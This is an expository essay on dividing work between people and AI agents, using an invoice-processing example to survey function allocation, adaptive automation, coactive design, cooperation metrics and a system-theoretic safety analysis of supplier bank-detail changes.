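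Jamieson and Skraaning are more pessimistic about models that predict performance from the level of automation. They report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human-factors models were of little use in predicting how people performed. This weakens the case for the checks that Parasuraman and colleagues recommend, because a designer who can't predict workload or awareness from the level of automation has to build the system to measure them.

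Robert Fuld went further in 2000, calling function allocation "a useful theory but not a practical method". Price and Pulliam's search of defence projects supports him, since designers were required to allocate functions systematically and apparently never did. The procedures also depend on judgments that two teams could easily make differently.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory but concede Fuld's point about practice, so their defence is little help to a company that has to decide soon. Gavan Lintern, answering critics who wanted to abandon the question of who does what, argued that human-factors specialists can't expect engineers to take them seriously if they have no concrete interest in that question. Pulliam and colleagues didn't expect to solve the problem, but thought that a procedure could at least ensure that designers considered it in an orderly way and left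 a record of their reasons. Such a record is useful when the company replaces the model behind its agent and needs to know which decisions depended on the old model's error rates.

Fuld's objection also has less force for agents than for power plants. Price and Pulliam complained that designers fixed their allocations in hardware or software, so a bad allocation could limit a system permanently. The invoice company can change much of its allocation by editing instructions and access rights. It could give the clerk the ten important suppliers for three months, then give the agent everything but the confirmations for the next three. It could plant the same number of false invoices in each period and compare how many the clerk catches.

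## Changing the allocation while the work is under way

The invoice company can change who does what without waiting three months. At month end, when the clerk has more exceptions than they have time to handle, the agent could take over the price disputes that the clerk normally settles, then hand that work back a few days later. This is *dynamic allocation*, and it is possible because there are many functions that either party can do acceptably.

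*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces the idea of changing the allocation during work to a 1970s US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The researchers noticed that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts lists didn't help settle who should act, and William Rouse, who worked on the problem, asked why a task had to belong to only one performer. Airline pilots now change the division of work several times per flight. They usually control both direction and height during takeoff, often give both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for landing.

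*Adaptive allocation* is dynamic allocation that follows a criterion, such as the person's workload. Not every change in allocation is adaptive. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use a runway that isn't equipped for it. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time, so the work moves to them when they are least able to take it on. The clerk would be in a similar position if the agent lost its connection to the supplier database on the last day of the month.

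### Who holds the power to switch

Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, compared how work moves between people and AI in customer-service software from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. A supervisor can step in at their own discretion, the AI system can hand over a case because it is uncertain, or the workflow can include a step that always goes to a person. A switch can therefore depend on the person's judgment, the agent's judgment, or a rule set in advance. The comparison relies largely on the vendors' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of the products' intended design than of their performance.

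Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger for a rule that changes the allocation. An event, such as a queue of more than 20 exceptions, is easy to detect but only a rough guide to how busy a particular person feels. Measurements such as heart rate or error rate fit the individual better, but people may dislike the monitoring, and performance may already have dropped by the time the system reacts. A model of the person could predict overload, but good models are hard to build.

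Many designers held that only a person should decide when to switch. Rouse objected that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. But a computer that makes the decision can also fail, so somebody has to monitor the switching as well as the work.

### Early experiments

Researchers tested these arguments mostly by giving people several tasks at once on a simulated control panel and automating one of the tasks part of the time. The results that Inagaki reviews are mixed. In a 1991 experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose for themselves when to automate another task. A 1994 experiment found that letting people choose could be less beneficial than letting the computer choose if the workload changed abruptly. Tired people were also less likely to turn the automation on when they should have.

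Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work keeps people alert. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display during three 30-minute sessions while doing two other tasks. All the groups were poor at noticing automation failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the engine task for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The benefit was similar whether everyone in a group got the manual period or only those who had been monitoring badly. This suggests that the invoice company might keep its clerk alert by having the clerk settle ordinary mismatches one morning a week, though the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

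Frequent switching also makes people lose track of who is doing what. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students control water levels while watching a set of gauges that a computer could take over. Results were best when the computer took over the gauges as performance fell and the student decided when to take them back. But with this arrangement, students relied heavily on the automation and more often responded to gauges the computer had taken over. In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the student made the switch, which reduced these errors.

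Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, also found an advantage in leaving the final decision to people. In an air traffic task with 40 novices, participants did better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. But answering a suggestion takes time, so this approach may be too slow for an emergency.

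People who are free to switch roles don't necessarily choose good moments. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players shared each move with an AI partner. Every turn, the player chose whether to pick the type of piece or the move, and the AI picked the other. Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, and the expected loss of position, as judged by a strong chess program, was about 29% higher after a switch, though switching may not have caused the weaker moves. In interviews, some players said they let the AI pick the piece to narrow their options under time pressure, and others said they picked it themselves to limit the damage the AI could do. One player thought the AI's moves were getting worse, although the researchers had fixed its strength for the whole game.

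### An agent that calls on people

With a language model, the agent itself can divide the work and decide when to involve someone. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, describe the person to the agent in much the same structured way as a piece of software it can call. The agent breaks the job down by hierarchical task analysis and marks each subtask as its own or as one that needs the person. It should involve the person for any of three reasons:

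- *Capability*: the subtask needs creativity, difficult judgment or action in the physical world.
- *Information*: the person has expertise, private knowledge or preferences that the agent lacks.
- *Authority*: someone has to take responsibility or give permission.

In the invoice job, these might be calling a supplier, knowing that a buyer wants to keep a particular supplier happy, and agreeing to a price above the one on the order.

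Tang and colleagues tested the framework with 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute assignments, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that left the person to lead. Both systems ran on GPT-4o.

| Average result | Human Tool | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Stories: quality, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
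| Stories: share of comparisons won, judged by people | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Stories: mental effort (lower is easier) | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also fell for travel planning, but not significantly. Quality improved substantially, but it is hard to attribute this to good decisions about when to ask, because participants praised the step-by-step guidance, which might have helped even if the agent had asked at random. The study also didn't measure how often the agent should have asked but didn't. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent, which would be more serious if the work involved other people's money.

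The authority category is the weakest part for company use. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how they liked to share decisions and information with an AI system, and the agent received their answers in its instructions. That suits someone planning their own holiday, but a clerk's preferences don't determine what the company permits. The instructions also require the agent to involve the person whenever a subtask needs authorisation, but the agent judges which subtasks those are, so it still has the power to switch.

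### Why the rate of asking is misleading

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a manager can't judge such an agent by how often it involves people. An agent may ask often because the person is better placed to act or because the agent can't do the work, and it may seldom ask because it is competent or because it doesn't notice that the person could do better.

To separate these explanations, the researchers first measured how well four models solved small mazes alone. Each model then shared a maze with a person. Both had a marker, and the team won when either marker reached the target. Only one marker could move per turn. The model could move its own, tell the person which way to go, or let the person choose the direction. The researchers varied who started two steps closer to the target and did not tell the model. The table shows how often the models involved the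 person on the first turn, with 40 games per condition. The last column averages the three before it.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal | Person closer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

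Command R involved the person exactly as often when the person was closer as it did, on average, when the person was not, yet it looks like the most cooperative model if judged by the average alone. An agent that asked at random on 27.5% of first turns would have the same average as GPT 5.6 Sol, but about two thirds of the random agent's requests would be pointless.

Four of the researchers played the human part. The study tested only four models, so the link between ability and good judgment is only an association. A plausible reason for the link is that a model has to work out both routes to know who is closer, which takes the same skill as solving the maze. The task was unusually favourable because the model could see the whole maze and both markers. Even so, the two best models acted alone in 7 of the 40 games in which the person was closer. The judgment would be harder for an invoice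 agent, which can't see what the clerk knows.

### The best delegate depends on what the person can tell apart

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, analyse the arrangement in which the person decides whether to hand over a case and doesn't review the result. The person can observe some features of the case and the agent can observe others. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, and the person must treat them all alike. Each case has a correct action, expressed as a number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the action taken. If the person hands over exactly those categories in which the agent's average loss is lower than their own, then

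team loss = P(1)·min[person(1), agent(1)] + P(2)·min[person(2), agent(2)] + …

where P is how often a category occurs and the other terms are each party's average loss in it.

Suppose a supplier bills $40 more than the order says, and the company has to decide how much of the $40 to pay. The clerk knows which suppliers are struggling, and the company wants to keep those in business. The agent can find out from the files whether anyone agreed to a price rise. The four cases are equally common, and the right payments are:

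| | No agreed rise | Agreed rise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy supplier | $0 | $40 |
| Struggling supplier | $40 | $40 |

The clerk always gets struggling suppliers right. For healthy ones, the clerk's best option is to pay $20, which gives a loss of 400. An agent designed for all four cases pays $20 if there is no agreed rise and $40 if there is, so its average loss is 200 for either kind of supplier. If the clerk hands only the healthy suppliers to this agent, the team's average loss is 100. A second agent, designed only for healthy suppliers, pays $0 if there is no agreed rise and $40 if there is. With the same handover, it reduces the team's loss to zero. Yet if each agent handled every case alone, the second agent's average loss would be 400, compared with 200 for the first.

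Now suppose the clerk can't tell which suppliers are struggling and must hand over everything or nothing. Working alone, the clerk would pay $30 every time and lose 300 on average, so the clerk would hand everything to the first agent and never use the second. The second agent, which was the better one before, is now the worse one, even though neither agent has changed.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that a designer can always get the best delegate by choosing the right set of the person's categories and optimising the delegate for those alone. An agent designed for every case can be worse for the team by an arbitrarily large margin. In their example with 16 kinds of case, choosing the right categories cuts the team's loss from 54.5 to about 5.3. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist for some situations, such as when one party observes only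 a few features that the other doesn't. A designer can also release an agent, see where people use it and redesign it for those cases. This doesn't always lead to the best design, but in simulations with many features it came close.

The model assumes that the person knows where the agent does better, and a clerk could learn this from experience. Greenwood and colleagues point out that the agent could instead hand cases to the person. In the example, the agent would keep the agreed rises and refer the rest. A clerk who knows that the referred cases have no agreed rise can settle them all correctly, because a healthy supplier without one should get nothing. The company should therefore tell the clerk why the agent refers cases. But this arrangement assumes that the agent knows where its own losses are high, which is much harder to accept.

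### One mismatch under three arrangements

Suppose a supplier invoices $2,300 for a $2,000 order and writes that the buyer agreed to the increase in March. The buyer did agree to an increase in March, but for a different product.

If the clerk decides when to change the allocation, the agent works on the dispute and the clerk can take it over at any time. A clerk who remembers the conversation in March would take it over. But at month end, the clerk might not open the list of disputes until after the agent has accepted the invoice.

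If the agent holds it, the agent looks for the agreement and finds an email from March in which the buyer accepts a higher price. It treats the email as proof and closes the case. It has no reason to ask the clerk, because nothing seems unclear to it.

Under a fixed rule, the agent must send every difference above $200 to the clerk before accepting it. The rule catches this case no matter how convincing the email is or how busy the clerk is, although the supplier may have to wait. It would also send the clerk many disputes that the agent could settle well, which adds to approval fatigue, and it would let through an overcharge of $190.

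The company could combine these approaches. The rule would set the minimum that goes to the clerk, the agent could refer more, and the clerk could take over anything.

### Errors that the agent does not recognise

The agent's referrals are useful only if it recognises the cases it would get wrong. If it would settle 10 of the month's 100 mismatches wrongly and asks about 12, the number of errors that get through depends on which 12 it chooses. One gets through if the 12 include nine of those 10 cases, and eight get through if they include only two, though the rate of asking is 12% in both cases. Recognising an error tends to take the same knowledge as avoiding it, as in the maze. Misunderstanding the email from March, for example, makes an agent more confident.

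Some products already reallocate work based on the software's confidence. According to Wulf and colleagues, ServiceNow's virtual agent typically passes a conversation to a person when its confidence in what the user wants falls below about 60%. A threshold like this is of little use until someone has checked the stated confidence against how often the software is right, and even an accurate confidence figure doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be.

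Low confidence is therefore a good reason for the agent to ask, but high confidence shouldn't be enough to give it permission to act. The clerk could find out what the agent misses by rechecking a random sample of the 88 mismatches it settled without asking. If eight of them were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those eight nearly nine times in ten.

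## Interdependence analysis and coactive design

Critics of the Fitts list use the term *substitution myth* for the idea that a machine can take over a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. The same objection applies to most of the methods so far, including dynamic allocation. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that lists of who does what can't improve coordination between people and automation, because automation changes the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker later added that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected, rather than removing a human weakness. He and Woods would therefore ask how to make people and machines work well together instead of asking who does what.

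### New work and new weaknesses

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a study of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to connect cables, label channels, reset the sensors to zero and arrange a window on the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the technicians had to set it up again before each operation.

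New weaknesses can be much more serious than extra work. The Boeing 737 MAX had software meant to compensate for differences from earlier models, and Boeing insisted that pilots moving to it needed no extra training. Nobody told the pilots that the software existed. In two fatal accidents it put the aircraft into a dive, and the pilots had little chance of responding.

In offices, the extra work often falls on someone other than the person using the AI system. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work passed on by colleagues. They estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* gives engineers a template that adds supervision work to a system model whenever a machine takes over a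 person's task.

These cases show that an allocation can leave out important work and risks, but they don't show that designers can stop allocating. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, accepts that the critics raise real problems but warns that their solutions could cripple the discipline if widely adopted. Thomas Sheridan pointed out in 2004 that nobody had yet defined cooperation with a machine in terms that people could use. He, Parasuraman and Wickens also objected that the critics had caricatured their framework of stages and levels as "abracadabra".

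The replies are convincing on this point. Someone at the invoice company has to decide whether the agent's login can change the supplier database, and wanting the clerk and the agent to get along doesn't settle that. The critics' evidence is better used as a reason to check each allocation for the new work and blind spots it creates.

In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, a forum post for human-factors specialists, Michael Rayo asks colleagues to drop the term during the current AI boom. He argues that a machine that can perform a function independently may still not perform it acceptably, and that designers also need to plan how people and machines move from one arrangement to another.

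Critics who want better teamwork still have to tell engineers what to build. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) proposes that users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a reason to step in. Coactive design, developed mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), turns similar ideas into a procedure.

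### Hard and soft interdependence

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) start by criticizing levels of automation. "Autonomy" can mean that a machine works without help or that it works without outside control (roughly, ability and authority), and a single scale mixes the two. Almost any machine also counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough.

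They also show what a level of automation leaves out. Suppose the agent lists three ways to settle a price mismatch and waits for the clerk to tell it to choose. If the company raises the level so that the agent chooses without waiting, the clerk no longer sees the list. The clerk loses a chance to direct the agent and the information needed to notice that another option would suit the supplier better.

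In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) define a party's *capacity* as everything it needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships that parties use to manage what they need from each other in joint work. Interdependence is *hard* if the work can't go ahead without it, as when a robot can't lift a heavy object unaided. It is *soft* if one party could manage alone but does better with the other's contribution, such as a warning or the message "I'm running late". Johnson and colleagues have observed that handling soft interdependence well often separates great teams from good ones, but they report no measurements of this.

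One relationship can create the need for another. A blind person can rely on a guide dog to see the way, but then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go.

A designer supports interdependence by meeting three requirements:

- *Observability*: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge, and can interpret them.
- *Predictability*: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
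- *Directability*: each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a timely piece of information.

Observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions, so the agent must also be able to observe what the clerk knows. Observability is therefore broader than a feedback path in a safety engineer's control structure, which carries information only to the controller. Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each property and no more, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. For example, the clerk who receives hundreds of approval prompts gets plenty of information about the agent, but little of it is useful.

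### How to build the table

The main tool of the method is the interdependence analysis table. The analyst builds it in five steps:

1. Put a hierarchical task analysis in the left-hand columns.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, such as a piece of knowledge, a perception, a decision or a physical action.
3. Add a group of columns for each possible arrangement, with one party as the performer and the others as supporters.
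4. Rate each party by colour.
5. Choose which relationships to support, and write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The colours mean different things in the two kinds of column.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
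| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to supply what is missing |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

A red supporter is not a problem if the performer is green, because the performer doesn't need help. If the performer is yellow, nobody can make up for its errors, so the designer has to improve the performer.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot from Terrence Fong's research. The robot can avoid obstacles but can't reliably tell whether an obstacle is passable, so it is rated yellow as a performer. A person can improve its reliability, so the person is rated yellow as a supporter. For the person to help, the robot has to ask before it proceeds, the person has to see the obstacle, and the answer has to change the robot's route. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was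 uncertain. The design depends on how well the robot recognises its own uncertainty, and an invoice agent that decides when to refer a case has the same weakness.

### Three rows for the invoice job

The table below covers three suboperations, with the clerk and the agent each taking a turn as performer. The ratings are invented but plausible.

| Suboperation | Capacity needed | Agent performs | Clerk supports | Clerk performs | Agent supports |
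|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 The cause of the mismatch is clear | Knowledge of what buyer and supplier agreed | Yellow: misreads some old emails | Yellow: remembers conversations | Yellow: forgets some agreements | Yellow: searches old emails |
| 3.2 The supplier has a proposal | Wording that the supplier can act on | Green | Green: knows how the supplier works | Green | Green: drafts the email |
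| 4.1 A known contact has confirmed the change by telephone | A call to a number held before the request | Orange: finds the number but can't call | Orange: makes the call | Yellow: may dial a number that a thief planted | Yellow: points out recent changes of number |

Suppose the company lets the agent perform 3.1 and 3.2 and the clerk perform 4.1. The design requirements might be:

| Suboperation | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
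|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Clerk can open the email that the agent relies on | Agent always waits for the clerk if the difference exceeds $200 | Clerk's correction replaces the agent's conclusion |
| 3.2 | Agent can read the clerk's notes on the supplier | Agent checks the notes before every proposal | Clerk can change a note, and the agent follows the new version |
| 4.1 | Clerk can see when each telephone number last changed | Agent never prepares a payment to the new account before the call | Clerk can cancel the request |

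If the company only compared abilities, it would give 3.2 to the agent, which can settle the mismatch alone, and would probably miss the most useful part, the clerk's help. Suppose the clerk knows that one supplier's bookkeeper ignores any email without a delivery-note number. With that information, the agent might settle the mismatch with one email instead of three over two weeks.

An approval gate would be a poor way to pass on that knowledge. At one minute each, checking 100 mismatches would take the clerk 100 minutes every month. Writing a two-minute note on each of 40 suppliers would take 80 minutes once, and the agent could keep using the notes. Like the guide dog, the notes create a new need, because somebody has to keep them current. A clerk who no longer deals with suppliers will gradually have less to add.

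If the agent misapplied a genuine email in 3.1, as with the price rise agreed in March, its conclusion would still look well supported. The clerk therefore needs to see the email itself, including the product it concerns, and not just the conclusion.

The orange ratings in 4.1 could change quickly. If the company gave the agent a telephone line and a good voice model, the agent might be rated green as a performer, but the company's rule that a person must confirm every change of bank details would still apply. The colours record capacity, so the company has to write such rules down separately or risk losing them when it upgrades the agent.

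### The method in a robotics competition

The best-known evidence for coactive design comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, held in 2013 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. Each command took at least half a second to travel over the network. DARPA also limited how much data teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots.

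The IHMC team, which included some of the method's developers, accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could play a larger part. It won with 52 of 60 points, while the second-place team scored 39. The robot fell 12 times, so the team's success depended partly on recovering from problems.

Its interdependence table for picking up the hose led to quite different decisions about the subtasks. The operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance because of the network delay, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose in a picture, so the team didn't write software to do that. Neither the robot nor the operator could position the hand reliably, so the team let either of them do it and gave each ways to help the other.

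The team learned the most from an attempt to automate the grasp. They recorded the robot's actions during a successful attempt and played them back as a script. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team played the script one step at a time and displayed each action in advance. The operator still had to stop and write a new script after a failure, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

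In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time. The same change would help a company whose agent carries out a long sequence of tool calls, because a clerk who can only approve or reject the whole sequence has much the same problem as the operator had with the first script.

The team also kept the controls for setting individual arm joints, although the operator used them for only 1% of arm commands and gave the other 99% by moving a virtual arm on the screen. Without the joint controls, the team would have failed three of the five runs. Similarly, if an invoice company removed the clerk's ability to edit payments directly because the agent nearly always handles them, the clerk could be unable to correct a payment the agent got wrong.

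The result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The winning team may have had better engineers or better walking software, and no comparable team built the same robot software without an interdependence table. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The operator also gave one robot close attention for up to 30 minutes per attempt, which a clerk can't do for each of 1,000 invoices.

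IHMC has kept using coactive design. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, names it as one of three foundations of a system that controls humanoid robots as they open doors and move objects. The 20 characteristics Calvert wants in such a system include observability, predictability and directability. The thesis also covers robots going through doors fully automatically, so designing for teamwork doesn't rule out letting a robot work alone. Matt Johnson sat on the thesis committee, so this is evidence that the method has lasted within one laboratory, not that other groups find it useful.

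### Counting cooperation

Good results alone don't show that two parties cooperate, because one may be doing most of the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose counting the occasions on which one party's action makes a later action by the other possible. They describe each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and its *effects*, the facts that become true afterwards. An action a by one party and a later action b by the other are interdependent if

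effects(a) ⊆ preconditions(b)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If a player in a cooking game puts an onion on the counter and a partner picks it up, the first action supplies what the second requires. The exchange counts as *constructive* if the onion ends up in the soup, but not if the players merely pass it back and forth. In the invoice job, an exchange wouldn't count if the agent referred a case to the clerk and the clerk returned it unchanged.

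Biswas and colleagues used a new measure of interdependence to study AI agents paired with people and with computer models of people in the game Overcooked. Earlier researchers had called these agents cooperative because their teams scored well. The teams showed consistently little interdependence, and those with high scores didn't necessarily cooperate more. A person can make up for a partner who does nothing, particularly in kitchens where one player can make the soup alone. In preliminary experiments, adding the measure to the agents' training increased cooperation without lowering scores.

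More cooperation isn't always better, though. An agent that correctly settles a mismatch alone scores zero, but that is a good outcome for the company. The measure also misses much of the soft interdependence in coactive design. The agent can email the supplier without the clerk's note, so the note isn't a precondition and the measure doesn't count its contribution.

A questionnaire could measure some of what the count misses. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how far people feel part of a team. Across three studies with 409 people, the scales distinguished more cooperative partners from less cooperative ones. The company could use them to learn whether the clerk feels able to follow and redirect the agent, but a clerk who feels able to do so may still miss the agent's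 errors.

### When a combination does worse

Adding a person to an AI system's work does not necessarily help. Choudhuri and colleagues report that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations were more likely to help if people were good at judging when to rely on the AI system.

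Suppose, for example, that the agent settles 95 of 100 mismatches correctly and the clerk, working alone, settles 85. The clerk then reviews all the agent's settlements, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overrules 5% of the right ones. The review fixes 3 errors but introduces 4.75, so the pair gets about 93 right, which is better than the clerk alone but worse than the agent alone.

If p is the agent's error rate, d the share of errors that the clerk corrects and f the share of correct settlements that the clerk spoils, the review improves accuracy only if

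p·d > (1 − p)·f

At these rates, the clerk would have to correct more than 95% of the agent's errors for the review to help. As agents improve, p falls, and even a small tendency to overrule correct work can outweigh the benefit of correcting errors.

The condition counts all errors equally, but accepting false bank details costs the company far more than refusing correct ones, so a pair that makes more errors in total can still be much the better choice. An average over many kinds of task also can't show whether a particular clerk and agent work well together. In Greenwood and colleagues' later model, a pair can outperform both of its members when each has information that the other lacks, which is a reason for some optimism. Tang and colleagues' 2026 experiment doesn't show whether this happens in practice, because it compared two ways of combining a person with an AI system but didn't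 compare them with either party alone.

Observability may also have a drawback. Choudhuri and colleagues cite evidence that transparency can make people more likely to accept AI advice, whether or not it is correct. Making people think about a case first reduces overreliance, but they like the tool less. The company should therefore choose carefully what to make observable. A fluent explanation of why the agent relies on the email from March could make the clerk more likely to accept a mistake, while the order number in the email gives the clerk something to check.

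Before choosing a joint arrangement, the company could give the same 100 past mismatches to the agent alone, to a clerk who hasn't seen them, and to a similar clerk working with the agent. It would need all three results to tell whether the table had led to a better design or just a more complicated one.

### The cost of the table

The table grows quickly with the number of parties. With n parties, there are n possible performers and each arrangement needs n columns, so every row requires n² ratings. If each of the invoice job's 17 leaf operations needed three capacities, the table would have 51 rows. It would need 204 ratings for the clerk and the agent, and 459 with the buyer included. The company can limit the work by analysing only operations where errors would be serious or where one party could obviously help another, though it may then miss a useful relationship in an operation that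 looks ordinary.

It also has to keep revising the ratings. IHMC's operator could see the hose only after the team built a video display, so the table changed along with the software.

The colours are judgments, and yellow covers too wide a range of risk. The agent would be yellow for both invoice reading and changes of bank details, although the expected losses from errors are very different. If "complete reliability" is taken strictly, nearly everything a language model does would be yellow. Where the company has measured the error rate and the cost of errors, it could record them beside the colour.

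The method is less helpful for choosing among the relationships it identifies. Johnson and colleagues say that finding a mechanism for each requirement will likely remain "more of an art than a science", and they don't directly address how to control the overhead of working together. In the competition, their team could see some of that overhead in its data penalty. At the invoice company, the clerk's time and interruptions are easier to overlook.

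The table also has no column for who is accountable for the result, which is harder to settle when work is shared. Suppose the agent follows the clerk's note about a supplier and accepts a $300 price increase that the buyer never approved. A careful table would record that the clerk supplied the note, the agent sent the email and the buyer had negotiated the original price, but not who has to explain the increase.

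Custom may not settle who owns an outcome either. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 1,534 employees at a large technology company, people disagreed about whether AI should own outcomes. The company using the agent could add a column naming one person who owns the outcome of each suboperation. For 3.2, this would probably be whoever decides how much the agent may offer a supplier, even if that person never sees the individual emails.

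## System-theoretic process analysis and the limits of an agent's authority

Coactive design shows how the clerk and the agent can help each other, but it is less suited to finding ways their work could combine to cause harm. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a safety method from MIT, is used to find such combinations. Nancy Leveson built it on the premise that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed.

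The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors were also expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken.

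Older safety methods divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates. This works if components behave the same way together as they do alone. The p × c rule has a similar limitation, because it gives each operation its own probability of failure. An analyst using it could miss a thief who plants a false telephone number before asking for a change of bank details, because the agent could save the number and the clerk could call it without either making a mistake.

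### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. A *loss* is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, here that the plant must not release radioactive material.

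The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who directs what. A *control action* is a command by which one part of the system directs another. In the diagram, commands run down and feedback runs up. Each controller, whether a person or software, has a *process model*, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls. The process model in the lander's software was false. An arrow for a command shows only that the command can be sent, since the person or machine receiving it may not carry it out. The diagram can still expose faults, such as a controller that must make a decision without the feedback it needs.

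In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, which lead to a hazard in some context. There are four ways a control action can be unsafe:

1. The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
2. The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". The analyst still has to supply the context for each entry, because a command that was always unsafe would have no place in the design. For example, an aircraft needs its automatic brakes on landing, but they are dangerous during a normal takeoff. The context has to describe the actual conditions, so the analyst writes "brakes during takeoff" and not "brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing". At this stage the analyst also disregards existing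 safeguards, because the method assumes the worst case. An entry therefore stays in the analysis even if there is a later approval gate.

In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a safe one could fail to take effect. These explanations are called *loss scenarios*, and each may lead to a further constraint.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

In the invoice job, the losses are the company losing money and a supplier going unpaid. Two hazards could cause them: a payment order that names an account the supplier doesn't control, and a valid invoice that has no payment order by its due date.

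The control structure has four levels above the bank:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Sets the rules and the agent's access | Reports of changes and losses |
| Clerk | Approves or cancels a change, stops the agent | The supplier's answer by telephone, the bank's list of pending payments |
| Agent | Changes the account in the supplier's record, holds or releases payments | The saved record, the clerk's decision |
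| Payment software | Sends payment orders to the bank | The bank's acceptance |

Emails from suppliers enter from outside this structure. The company doesn't control who sends them, so this is where a thief would get in.

The next table takes one control action, the agent's command to change the account, through the four ways.

| Way | Unsafe case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supplier has closed its old account, and the agent leaves it in the record | The agent must make each confirmed change before the next payment to that supplier |
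| Given | The agent enters an account that the supplier doesn't control | The agent must enter only an account number that a known contact has read out, in a call to a number already on file |
| Wrong time or order | The agent changes the account before the call | No change before the call |
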